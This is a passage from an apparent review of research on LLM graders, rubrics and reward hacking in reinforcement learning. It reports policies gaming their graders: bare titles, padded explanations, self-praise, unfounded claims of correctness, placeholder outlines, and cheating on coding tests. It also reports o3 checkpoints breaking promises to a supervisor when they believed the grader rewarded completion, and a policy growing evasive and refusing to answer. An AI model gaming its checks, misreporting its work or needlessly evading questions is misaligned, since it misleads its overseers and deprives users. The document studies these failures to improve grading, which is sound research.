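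The Elo ratings in the table come from thousands of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the better of two essays. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The researchers rated the two rows separately, so ratings can only be compared within a row.

| Grader | Untrained model | Weak initial prompt | Expert's prompt | Prompt refined by GPT-4o | Evolving prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
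| 32B | 794 | 984 | 1084 | 970 | 1168 |
| 72B | 889 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 | 1244 |

The weak initial prompt worked fairly well. Both policies trained under it had ratings about 200 points above the untrained model's, and it was the best fixed prompt with the larger grader.

The collapse happened under the expert's prompt, which had been the best fixed prompt with the 32B grader. With the 72B grader, the policy learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and these titles often received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed, but all three runs used the same random seed, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

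It isn't clear why the larger grader gave high marks to bare titles. Kim and colleagues took the expert's prompt from an automated essay-scoring competition, and a rubric for real essays may have little reason to mention submissions that contain only a title. But the comparison shows that a prompt's quality depends on the grader using it, which a developer could miss by testing the prompt with a smaller model.

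The evolving prompt did best with both graders. It scored 145 points higher with the 32B grader, and 61 points higher with the 72B one, than a prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. Policies trained under the evolving prompt sometimes submitted only titles too, or switched to Chinese, but later revisions of the rubric dealt with this.

The fixed-prompt runs with the same grader differ only in the prompt, so comparing them shows the effect of the whole prompt but not of any particular sentence. Besides changing the wording, the evolving prompt added criteria and widened the scoring ranges. Because the policy trained on the raw totals, the available reward grew during training. In PPO, larger rewards can outweigh the KL penalty, so some of the improvement could have come from the larger rewards rather than better criteria.

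The benefit depended on the task. The next table shows percent accuracy with the 32B grader, first on predicting how an online community had judged real moral conflicts and then on competition mathematics.

| Task | Untrained model | Weak initial prompt | Prompt refined by GPT-4o | Evolving prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | 33.8 | 63.8 | 58.7 | 68.6 |
| Mathematics | 17.9 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 50.4 |

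The prompts made little difference in mathematics, where the grader checked only the final answer half of the time. On summaries of legislation, GPT-4o rated the policy trained under the prompt it had helped to refine 70 points above the one trained with the evolving prompt. But the latter's summaries overlapped more with human ones, so GPT-4o may have been favouring its own criteria.

### Lenient and strict graders for legal answers

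An experiment can use less compute by optimising the instructions a model receives and leaving its weights unchanged. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with free-text questions from Swiss law exams.

The search for a better prompt ran for six rounds. In each, a model answered 60 questions four times each, and the software picked out the answers that scored lower than those given under the original prompt. The same model then wrote a critique of what had gone wrong and edited its own instructions. The software kept the version that the grader scored highest on 240 other questions.

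The team ran the search separately with two graders. Under the original prompt, Qwen3-32B's average marks were about 1 to 6 points out of 100 higher than DeepSeek-V3's, so the team calls Qwen3-32B lenient and DeepSeek-V3 strict. The table shows how many points the new prompts gained on 2,541 test questions.

| Answering model | Optimised for lenient, marked by lenient | Optimised for lenient, marked by strict | Optimised for strict, marked by strict | Optimised for strict, marked by lenient |
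|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

For all four models, the gains carried over better from the lenient grader to the strict one than the other way round. For three of them, the prompt optimised for the lenient grader scored higher under the strict grader than the prompt optimised for the strict grader did.

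Elganayni and colleagues think the difference comes from the graders' feedback. DeepSeek-V3's feedback criticized things that answers had included, and the resulting prompts contained many restrictions, such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements", and rules about particular statutes from the practice questions. Qwen3-32B's feedback focused more on omissions and led to general advice about identifying the type of question and choosing a suitable structure, which is useful under any grader.

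The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that a developer should tell a grader to be lenient. Both graders received the same instructions, so the experiment compares two models rather than two wordings, and the models differ in more than severity. The researchers ran each search once and read only the ten answers with the largest gains, which were more detailed and legally plausible, but also longer. A short prompt also has limited capacity to exploit a grader, while reinforcement learning changes the weights and could exploit a lenient grader much more thoroughly.

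### Earlier work on written principles

Developers steered models with written principles before detailed rubrics became common. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which a model revises and compares answers according to a list of principles, called a constitution. In one test, the number of principles used for the revisions did not significantly affect how harmless the results were.

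In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) asked whether a long list of principles was necessary. They compared principles that discourage specific traits, such as expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, with a general instruction to do what is best for humanity. A feedback model read one principle and two answers, then chose the better one. They then trained a preference model to predict those choices so that it could supply rewards.

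Two of these preference models learned from the same questions and answers and differed only in the principles. The general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones for some traits, but worse overall. It was weakest on statements that insisted on an AI's own identity, where the preference model rated the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. It also worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. The comparison tests the preference models that supply the reward, not a policy trained with them.

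Kundu and colleagues then trained three policies for 500 steps from the same starting model:

- The first policy's preference model had learned only from comparisons under the general principle.
- The second's had also learned from human judgments of helpfulness.
- The third's had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and from comparisons under the older, more specific principles about harm.

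On 65 questions about power, survival and similar topics, the two policies trained with the general principle expressed fewer worrying desires than the third. Crowdworkers judged the second policy to be as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless. The first policy did well until about step 250 and then became evasive, telling users to consult human experts instead of answering.

The differences between these policies can't all come from the principles. The general principle and the older ones were used to judge answers to different questions, and the evasive policy was the only one trained without human data on helpfulness. Kundu and colleagues attribute its evasiveness to the missing data.

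*SALMON* (2023) trained a reward model that could follow new principles during reinforcement learning, which made the principles easier to change. When policies in early experiments gave high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, the researchers added a principle discouraging this to the reward model's instructions.

Later comparisons suggest that the level of detail in a constitution matters for some skills but not others. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, used four constitutions to improve how models talk to patients in medical interviews. In comparisons by 215 people, the detailed constitutions did better on emotional qualities. None of the four beat the baseline on the practical skills of gathering and giving information.

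A constitution can also give reasons for its rules, and Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether those reasons affect training. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest, never gaming an evaluation and being pro-America. The first gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the pro-America rule, for example by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

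The trained models learned the reasons. When the researchers asked them to explain a choice, the model trained on the second constitution cited its constitution, and the one trained on the third cited American outcomes. But their behaviour differed little. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three models learned to give such answers at similar rates and made the same kinds of excuses for them.

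This comparison doesn't isolate the grader's wording either. Each constitution also shaped the documents and example answers used to train the model before reinforcement learning, and the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. Small differences caused by the wording could have gone unnoticed.

### How goblins escaped from a personality

A behaviour rewarded under one set of instructions can also appear under others. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models started using goblins and gremlins as metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

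OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The Nerdy personality came from a system prompt and a separate reward signal. The system prompt, given to the model that answered users, described it as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. The passages OpenAI has published from this prompt don't mention goblins. The reward signal was designed to encourage the personality, and OpenAI applied it only when the personality was active. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

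OpenAI hasn't published the instructions behind that reward or said whether it came from a language model with a grader prompt, so the case can't show whether any wording favoured goblins, or which wording did.

During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. It also describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's answers in later training. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, and that model mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI didn't report a comparison run without the reward, so its account doesn't show how much each route contributed.

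### When does a behaviour stay in its context?

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed up with a controlled experiment on smaller models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, reason concisely, flatter users or cheat on coding tests. They trained each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, with a separate model for each combination, 120 in all.

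They measured how narrowly each behaviour had been learned by taking its rate under the training prompt and subtracting its average rate under other prompts that didn't ask for it. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with the others, a difference of only 16.6 percentage points.

The researchers' explanation is that a model has a default personality, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to that default changes the default itself, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, while training under a more unusual prompt mostly changes how the model behaves with that prompt.

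The more a system prompt changed the model's internal activations before fine-tuning, compared with no system prompt, the narrower the later learning tended to be. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also changed the distance directly, using a prompt that described a playful mentor. Goblins learned under this prompt appeared mostly under it, with a difference of 61.9 points. The researchers then repeated the test, but first trained the model with this prompt to respond to web text as it would with no prompt. The difference fell to 51.3 points for goblins, from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating.

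The playful mentor result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's account, even though the goblin mentions stayed mostly in the mentor context, because the two measures differ. OpenAI reports that goblin mentions rose by a similar proportion from very different starting rates, so the Nerdy habit would still look concentrated in its own context on Zhao and colleagues' measure. Training history may matter too. When Zhao and colleagues' models had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the later difference between contexts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Goblins in OpenAI's fine-tuning examples could have had a similar effect, although nobody has tested this.

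All of these experiments taught the behaviour with example answers, without a grader. A smaller experiment used GRPO on coding problems, with a flawed program as the grader. The program accepted any answer that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The policy learned to cheat in this way, and did so on 49.8% of problems under the system prompt used in training and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

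Penalising changes in how the model behaves when it has no system prompt reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, and the policy kept most of its accuracy gain. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated cheating, but the policy lost much of that gain. Because the grader was a program, this experiment shows how far a learned behaviour can spread, but not how a grader's wording affects it.

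### What a model believes about its grader

A model might also learn to try to satisfy graders in general, so information about a grader's preferences could change its behaviour without further reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers didn't put the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

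The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive than the early one to what it believed about the grader. Believing that graders value honesty made it break the promise less often. The opposite belief changed little, since the checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often.

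A similar trend appeared with arbitrary coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later o3 checkpoints more strongly favored the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the documents instead gave users and developers conflicting preferences, the results changed comparatively little.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

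These experiments changed the model's beliefs about the grader, not the grader's instructions, so they can't show how training with a different grader prompt would have changed o3. The checkpoints also came from a run without safety training. The results do suggest another way a grader's wording could matter, since a model that has learned to seek reward could act on a description of the grading instructions even if no grader ever used them.

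## Which grading errors do models find and exploit?

A policy tends to exploit the grading errors that overrate answers it already sometimes writes. A grader's average accuracy doesn't reveal those errors, because it is measured on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy towards whatever the grader scores too highly.

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, random grading errors mostly delayed learning, while errors the model being trained could trigger changed what it learned. So if a grader passes every wrong answer that cites an invented theorem, it can do more damage with 1% of its verdicts wrong than a grader that gets a random 10% wrong.

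### More accurate, but easier to fool

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in mathematics. A program compared the policy's final answer with the correct one, and a 1.5-billion-parameter grader rechecked any answer the program rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, fine-tuning the grader raised the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recovered from 49% to 62%.

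But after about 450 training iterations, the policy had learned to fool the fine-tuned grader, while a policy trained with the original grader showed no sign of this. At their best checkpoints, the two policies averaged 55.6% and 57.3% respectively on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the program alone. Fine-tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned grader's prompt included the question and the two answers, while the original grader's prompt included only the answers.

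The direction of the errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which features of the request decided the outcome, so they knew every explanation's true score. Training on that true score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the policy with flawed graders. One checked only whether the features an explanation cited were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations with them, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Random grading errors only weakened the learning signal, and a language model grader that mostly ranked explanations correctly did no harm. In ten repetitions with other models and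 settings, the grader that allowed padding always lowered the true score compared with training on exact rewards, but by amounts the researchers couldn't predict.

A policy can give more correct answers even as it exploits the grader more often. If the grader accepts a share p of its answers, and a share q of those are exploits, then p(1 − q) of its answers are correct. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and q from 0.3 to 0.4, the correct share rises from 0.35 to 0.42. If p then reaches 0.8 and q reaches 0.6, the correct share falls to 0.32. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) counts only this decline as reward hacking. In its experiments, the correct share fell from the start when exploits initially made up half of the accepted answers, fell only later when they made up 30%, and did not fall during the run when they made up 10%.

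### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of what a policy is learning comes from grading errors. Every 25 training steps, they compare the current answers with those from the previous check and pick out the criteria that have just gained credit from the training grader. The exploitation rate is

E = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

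Suppose a policy's answer to the ship question newly earns credit for criterion 1, with weight 5, and criterion 3, with weight 2. If all three members of the reference panel reject the credit for criterion 3, the rate is 2/7, or 29%. The rate probably understates the problem, because a credit counts as undeserved only if all three members reject it.

One seven-billion-parameter policy was trained on medical questions and another on scientific ones, each once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All four runs used the same prompt and settings.

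| Subject | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the new credit was undeserved. The strong grader's rate of undeserved credit showed no upward trend but stayed well above zero.

The weak grader's 63% rate in science covers only new credit, so it doesn't show how much of the grader's credit was wrong at the start. A criterion that loses its credit at one check and regains it at the next counts as new again. Deserved credit may be more stable than lucky credit, which would push the rate up.

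On HealthBench, an outside test, the medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.316. Training with the weak grader did help at first, but its marks kept rising after the policy had stopped improving on HealthBench. Yang and colleagues found a similar divergence between their two graders.

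Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The panel is expensive, so they also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak grader's scores never gave a reason to stop training.

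The same test showed that the policy had learned little from training. Before training, the medical policy scored 0.25 with the panel, or 0.75 when the policy's prompt included the rubric. Training with the weak grader never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the grader's error behind each of 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples here illustrate these groups using the ship rubric.

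| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Half-met compound criterion | 36.0% | Credits criterion 1 because the answer says the ship pushes water aside, although it doesn't mention the water's weight |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Credits criterion 2 because the answer mentions air in the hull, although it never says that this lowers the ship's density |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | Credits criterion 3 because the answer says that steel is heavy, although it doesn't say that a solid lump would sink |

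The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training. The policy received more undeserved credit, but of the same kinds.

In most errors in the first group, the answer met only one of two joint requirements. These errors made up 32.9% of all the undeserved credit, even though the prompt contained the sentence "Only return true if all of the criteria are met". That sentence may have prevented many more such errors, but there was no run without it for comparison.

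### When the rubric is the problem

A policy can also raise its score without any grading error if the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

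The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. The trained policy gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubric design made this likely because scoring was additive, so each extra item was an easy way to gain points. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the criteria for what to avoid.

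The comparison without a rubric also depended on wording. The panel had instructions to score conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. A prompt that asked only which answer was more helpful might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. The result also depends on the questions. The trained policy's overall rating fell by 1.02 points on the original questions but by only 0.24 on HealthBench, where rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults.

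A stronger grader still limited the fall in ratings. One panel member's overall rating of the policy fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### Adding a known bias

Ordinary graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace an exploit to its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add a single bias themselves. One grader scores the answer against the rubric. A second checks only for a chosen pattern, and the policy receives

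reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the pattern is present, otherwise 0).

The four patterns were particular words, a friendly or polite closing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid layout. Wang and colleagues tested each one on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, training a four-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the bonus had become a noticeable part of the average reward and the pattern was common among the highest-scoring answers.

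| Task | Pattern | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the pattern appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the pattern was more common in good answers. Within each task, hacking started later for patterns with lower ratios. Ordinary training discourages patterns that tend to appear in poor answers. It makes a pattern more common if it tends to appear in good answers, and the policy then receives the bonus more often.

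Six runs are few, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a pattern was to begin with. This initial frequency may explain why no hacking appeared in two settings, friendly closings in instruction following and rigid layouts in medicine. Wang and colleagues think both patterns were too rare for the policy to come across the bonus often enough, but they didn't test this with longer training.

Once hacking had started, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the pattern. In almost every run, use of the pattern rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the rigid layout, which the untrained policy produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three patterns.

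A larger bonus made hacking start sooner but didn't help the policy learn the layout any faster. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, hacking with the layout started at steps 316, 301 and 262. In each case, it then took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers.

Hacking reduced performance on the task itself. On an instruction-following test, the policy scored 33.3 after training without a bias and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with one. In medicine, self-praise reduced performance the most, lowering the HealthBench score from the untrained model's 42.8 to 36.1. Training without a bias raised it to 47.4.

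Anyone who compares early and late answers in the training logs can see these exploits. An AI agent that made this comparison, without seeing the rubric score and the bonus separately, placed the start of hacking within six steps of the reference window in all six runs. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the runs.

### Predicting the first exploit

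A policy can discover an exploit only if it writes the triggering text and the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. For each kind of exploit, they calculate

exposure = N × (how often the policy writes it) × (how often the grader accepts it),

where N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step. The result is the number of times per step that the exploit would earn a reward at the start of training.

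In one of their runs, with N = 256, the policy wrote false claims of authority in 2.13% of its answers, and the grader accepted them 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy wrote empty explanations of why the answer was correct in only 0.59% of its answers, and the grader accepted those 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the claims of authority first.

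Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of exploit, including meaningless symbols, random characters, instructions addressed to the grader, and verdicts hidden in formatting. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered mathematics questions, and a grader compared each answer with the correct one. The untrained policy used these exploits only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained them. They varied how common each exploit was and used seven graders.

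The policy exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit was also the one the grader accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in 2. In six more runs, the researchers planted two exploits at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different first exploits. Exposure predicted correctly in all six.

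The study also confirmed what Huang, Zeng and colleagues saw. Their fine-tuned grader was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs on hard questions, while it exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the grader more willing to accept some kinds of nonsense, which rarely appear in normal accuracy tests.

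All the exploitation happened on hard questions. At the start of training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of answers to hard questions and 65% of answers to easy ones. Because accepted answers were rarer on hard questions, an accepted exploit there had an advantage about 2.6 times as large. But the hard and easy questions came largely from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

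Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit took hold later, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only something the grader accepts more often can score above average.

In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues also added a rule that blocked one exploit. The policy found another exploit every time, and exposure correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. When they blocked the exploit that had come first in the original run, the next one took hold only 10 or 20 steps later. All of this required the exploits to be fairly common, and the researchers made them common artificially. A developer who checks only for known exploits could also miss a new one.

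### How fast and how deep

One theory is that hacking depends on how far the grader's ability exceeds the policy's, and another is that it depends on the grader's quality alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to distinguish between them by pairing two small policies with graders of several sizes on school mathematics problems. The grader saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution's final answer was right.

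The table covers the smaller policy, which had half a billion parameters. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Grader | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start (%) | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 (%) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27 | 86 | 25 |
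| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45 | 99 | 9 |

The policy's accuracy was 33% before training. By step 150, no grader in the table had improved it, and most had made it worse. Rewards based on the correct answers didn't clearly improve this policy either, but they raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points, a gain that none of the graders produced.

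Better graders were fooled less deeply. Wang measures depth as how far the acceptance rate for wrong answers has moved from its starting value towards 100%. Over 12 pairings of policy and grader, depth correlated with AUC at −0.69. Within each model family, the larger grader was fooled less deeply, but size didn't explain all the differences. The three graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached depths of 37%, 67% and 85%.

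Two comparisons of hacking speed, both planned in advance, went against the theory about the gap in ability. The smaller policy with the 3B grader had a larger gap than the larger policy with the 7B grader, so hacking should have taken at least as long. Instead, hacking reached a depth of 50% after about 26 steps with the smaller policy and 90 with the larger one. The second comparison showed the same pattern, at 19 and 37 steps.

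However, 12 pairings are too few to distinguish the two theories statistically for either speed or depth. The grader was at least as large as the policy in all but one pairing, so the results provide little evidence about weak graders supervising strong policies.

Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict the depth of hacking. He used earlier runs to choose the most promising of eight candidate measures, fixed the prediction formula, and then trained against three new graders. The chosen measure ordered two of the three pairs of graders correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. Random guessing would order three graders perfectly one time in six, so the test can't show whether either measure predicts the depth of hacking.

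The wrong answers that fooled the graders in this experiment were mostly ordinary mistakes, unlike the exploits in the previous one. Of 220 such answers, 127 set the problem up incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. The difference between the experiments is probably due to whether the graders saw the correct answer. A grader that has it can reject 31 at once, so the exploits that still work are mainly odd text that disrupts the comparison. Without it, a grader can be fooled by an ordinary mistake in fluent prose.

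### What follows for the wording of a prompt

Most of these experiments changed the grader model or gave it a bias while keeping the instructions fixed, so they don't show how much a different role line or credit rule would have changed the exploitation. They do show that good instructions aren't enough on their own. Lyu and colleagues used one prompt that instructs the grader to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. Under that prompt, Qwen3.6-35B still accepted one kind of answer made up only of symbols on 84.7% of problems. A related model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 1.5% of problems under the same prompt.

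*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a rare case where the grading instructions changed. A trained model's answers included claims that they were correct, and their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a grader re-marked them with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone.

A developer could compare two wordings of a grader prompt by their exposure rather than by their average agreement with experts. They would sample answers from the policy about to be trained, find the kinds of answer each prompt overrates, and multiply how often each kind occurs by how often the prompt overrates it. By this measure, a sentence in the prompt that stops a common exploit could matter more than one that fixes many rare errors.

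The results on hard questions also suggest that strict prompts carry a risk. GRPO gives extra weight to an attempt that is the only one in its group to pass. If a strict prompt fails every honest attempt in a group but passes a single exploit, training would reinforce that exploit. Nobody has yet tested this by training under strict and lenient versions of the same prompt.

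## Can better grading instructions prevent the exploitation?

Better instructions can stop a particular exploit from earning reward, but no experiment has shown that they prevent exploitation in general. Researchers have required graders to give evidence, hidden parts of the rubric, repaired the rubric before training, used a program to check the criteria that can be checked that way, and trained graders to reason before grading. Several of these change more than the wording of the instructions. Requiring evidence is the most direct change in wording, and it has a large effect on scores, but researchers have only tested it by regrading answers that their policies had already written.

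### Demanding evidence

The policy in *OPD Before RL* learned to vouch for its answers instead of completing them. It first imitated a larger model's answers to science questions. The larger model had seen the rubrics and had been told to maximise its score. During reinforcement learning, the grader returned true or false for each criterion without explanation. In one case, the policy claimed that its answer contained a full physics derivation and met the rubric's criteria. The answer got full marks even though the derivation was missing. Another policy's answer, which included real formulas, got 0.648 out of 1.

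By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for claims of this kind. The researchers had the same grader re-mark the flagged answers under a stricter prompt, which ruled out credit for claims alone and required a supporting quotation for each content criterion it credited. Software then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for content.

The new prompt cut the average score from 0.83 to 0.42, and the score fell only slightly further, to 0.40, after the check on quotations. The prompt introduced the ban on claims and the demand for quotations together, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

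By then, all eight answers in 41.2% of groups also had full marks under the original grading, so the rubric gave GRPO no differences to learn from in those groups.

The researchers did all the training with the original prompt. They used the stricter prompt only for regrading, and a similar one for their final tests. If they had trained with the stricter prompt, the policy might have learned to write real derivations or just text that looks good when quoted.

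The re-marking also gives little evidence about how often the stricter prompt would reject sound work. A comparison policy's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and the grader re-marked only those. That policy had trained under the same original prompt but made few such claims, possibly because it had learned from the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on the policy's own answers instead of copying complete answers.

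In another run, the larger model wasn't told to maximise its score, and it developed a different exploit. It wrote outlines that told the reader to discuss a topic or provide an example, instead of doing so itself. One outline got 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and re-marking them with a demand for evidence lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A ban on claims of correctness wouldn't have covered these outlines, because they make no such claims.

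He et al. trained a policy with extra rubric criteria against gaming. When they removed these criteria, the policy tended to write overlong answers and stray text that misled the grader, though they give no figures for this effect. Blocking known exploits may also just lead to new ones, since the policies of Lyu et al. found another exploit every time a rule blocked one.

### Hiding part of the rubric

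Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the model isn't trained against a fixed rubric. It always keeps at least three criteria. The grader still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading calls.

If the software hides half of the stroke rubric's ten criteria at each step, no single criterion is sure to earn a policy reward every time. When it hides criteria 5 and 7 to 10, answer A, which says to call an ambulance, scores 1.00, and answer B, which doesn't, scores 0.58. When it hides criteria 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 instead, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.62.

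Averaged over many steps, though, the hiding doesn't favour A or B. If the software hides each criterion with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group, in rubric points, shrinks by a factor of 1 − f. GRPO cancels that rescaling. What remains is noise in the lead, with variance

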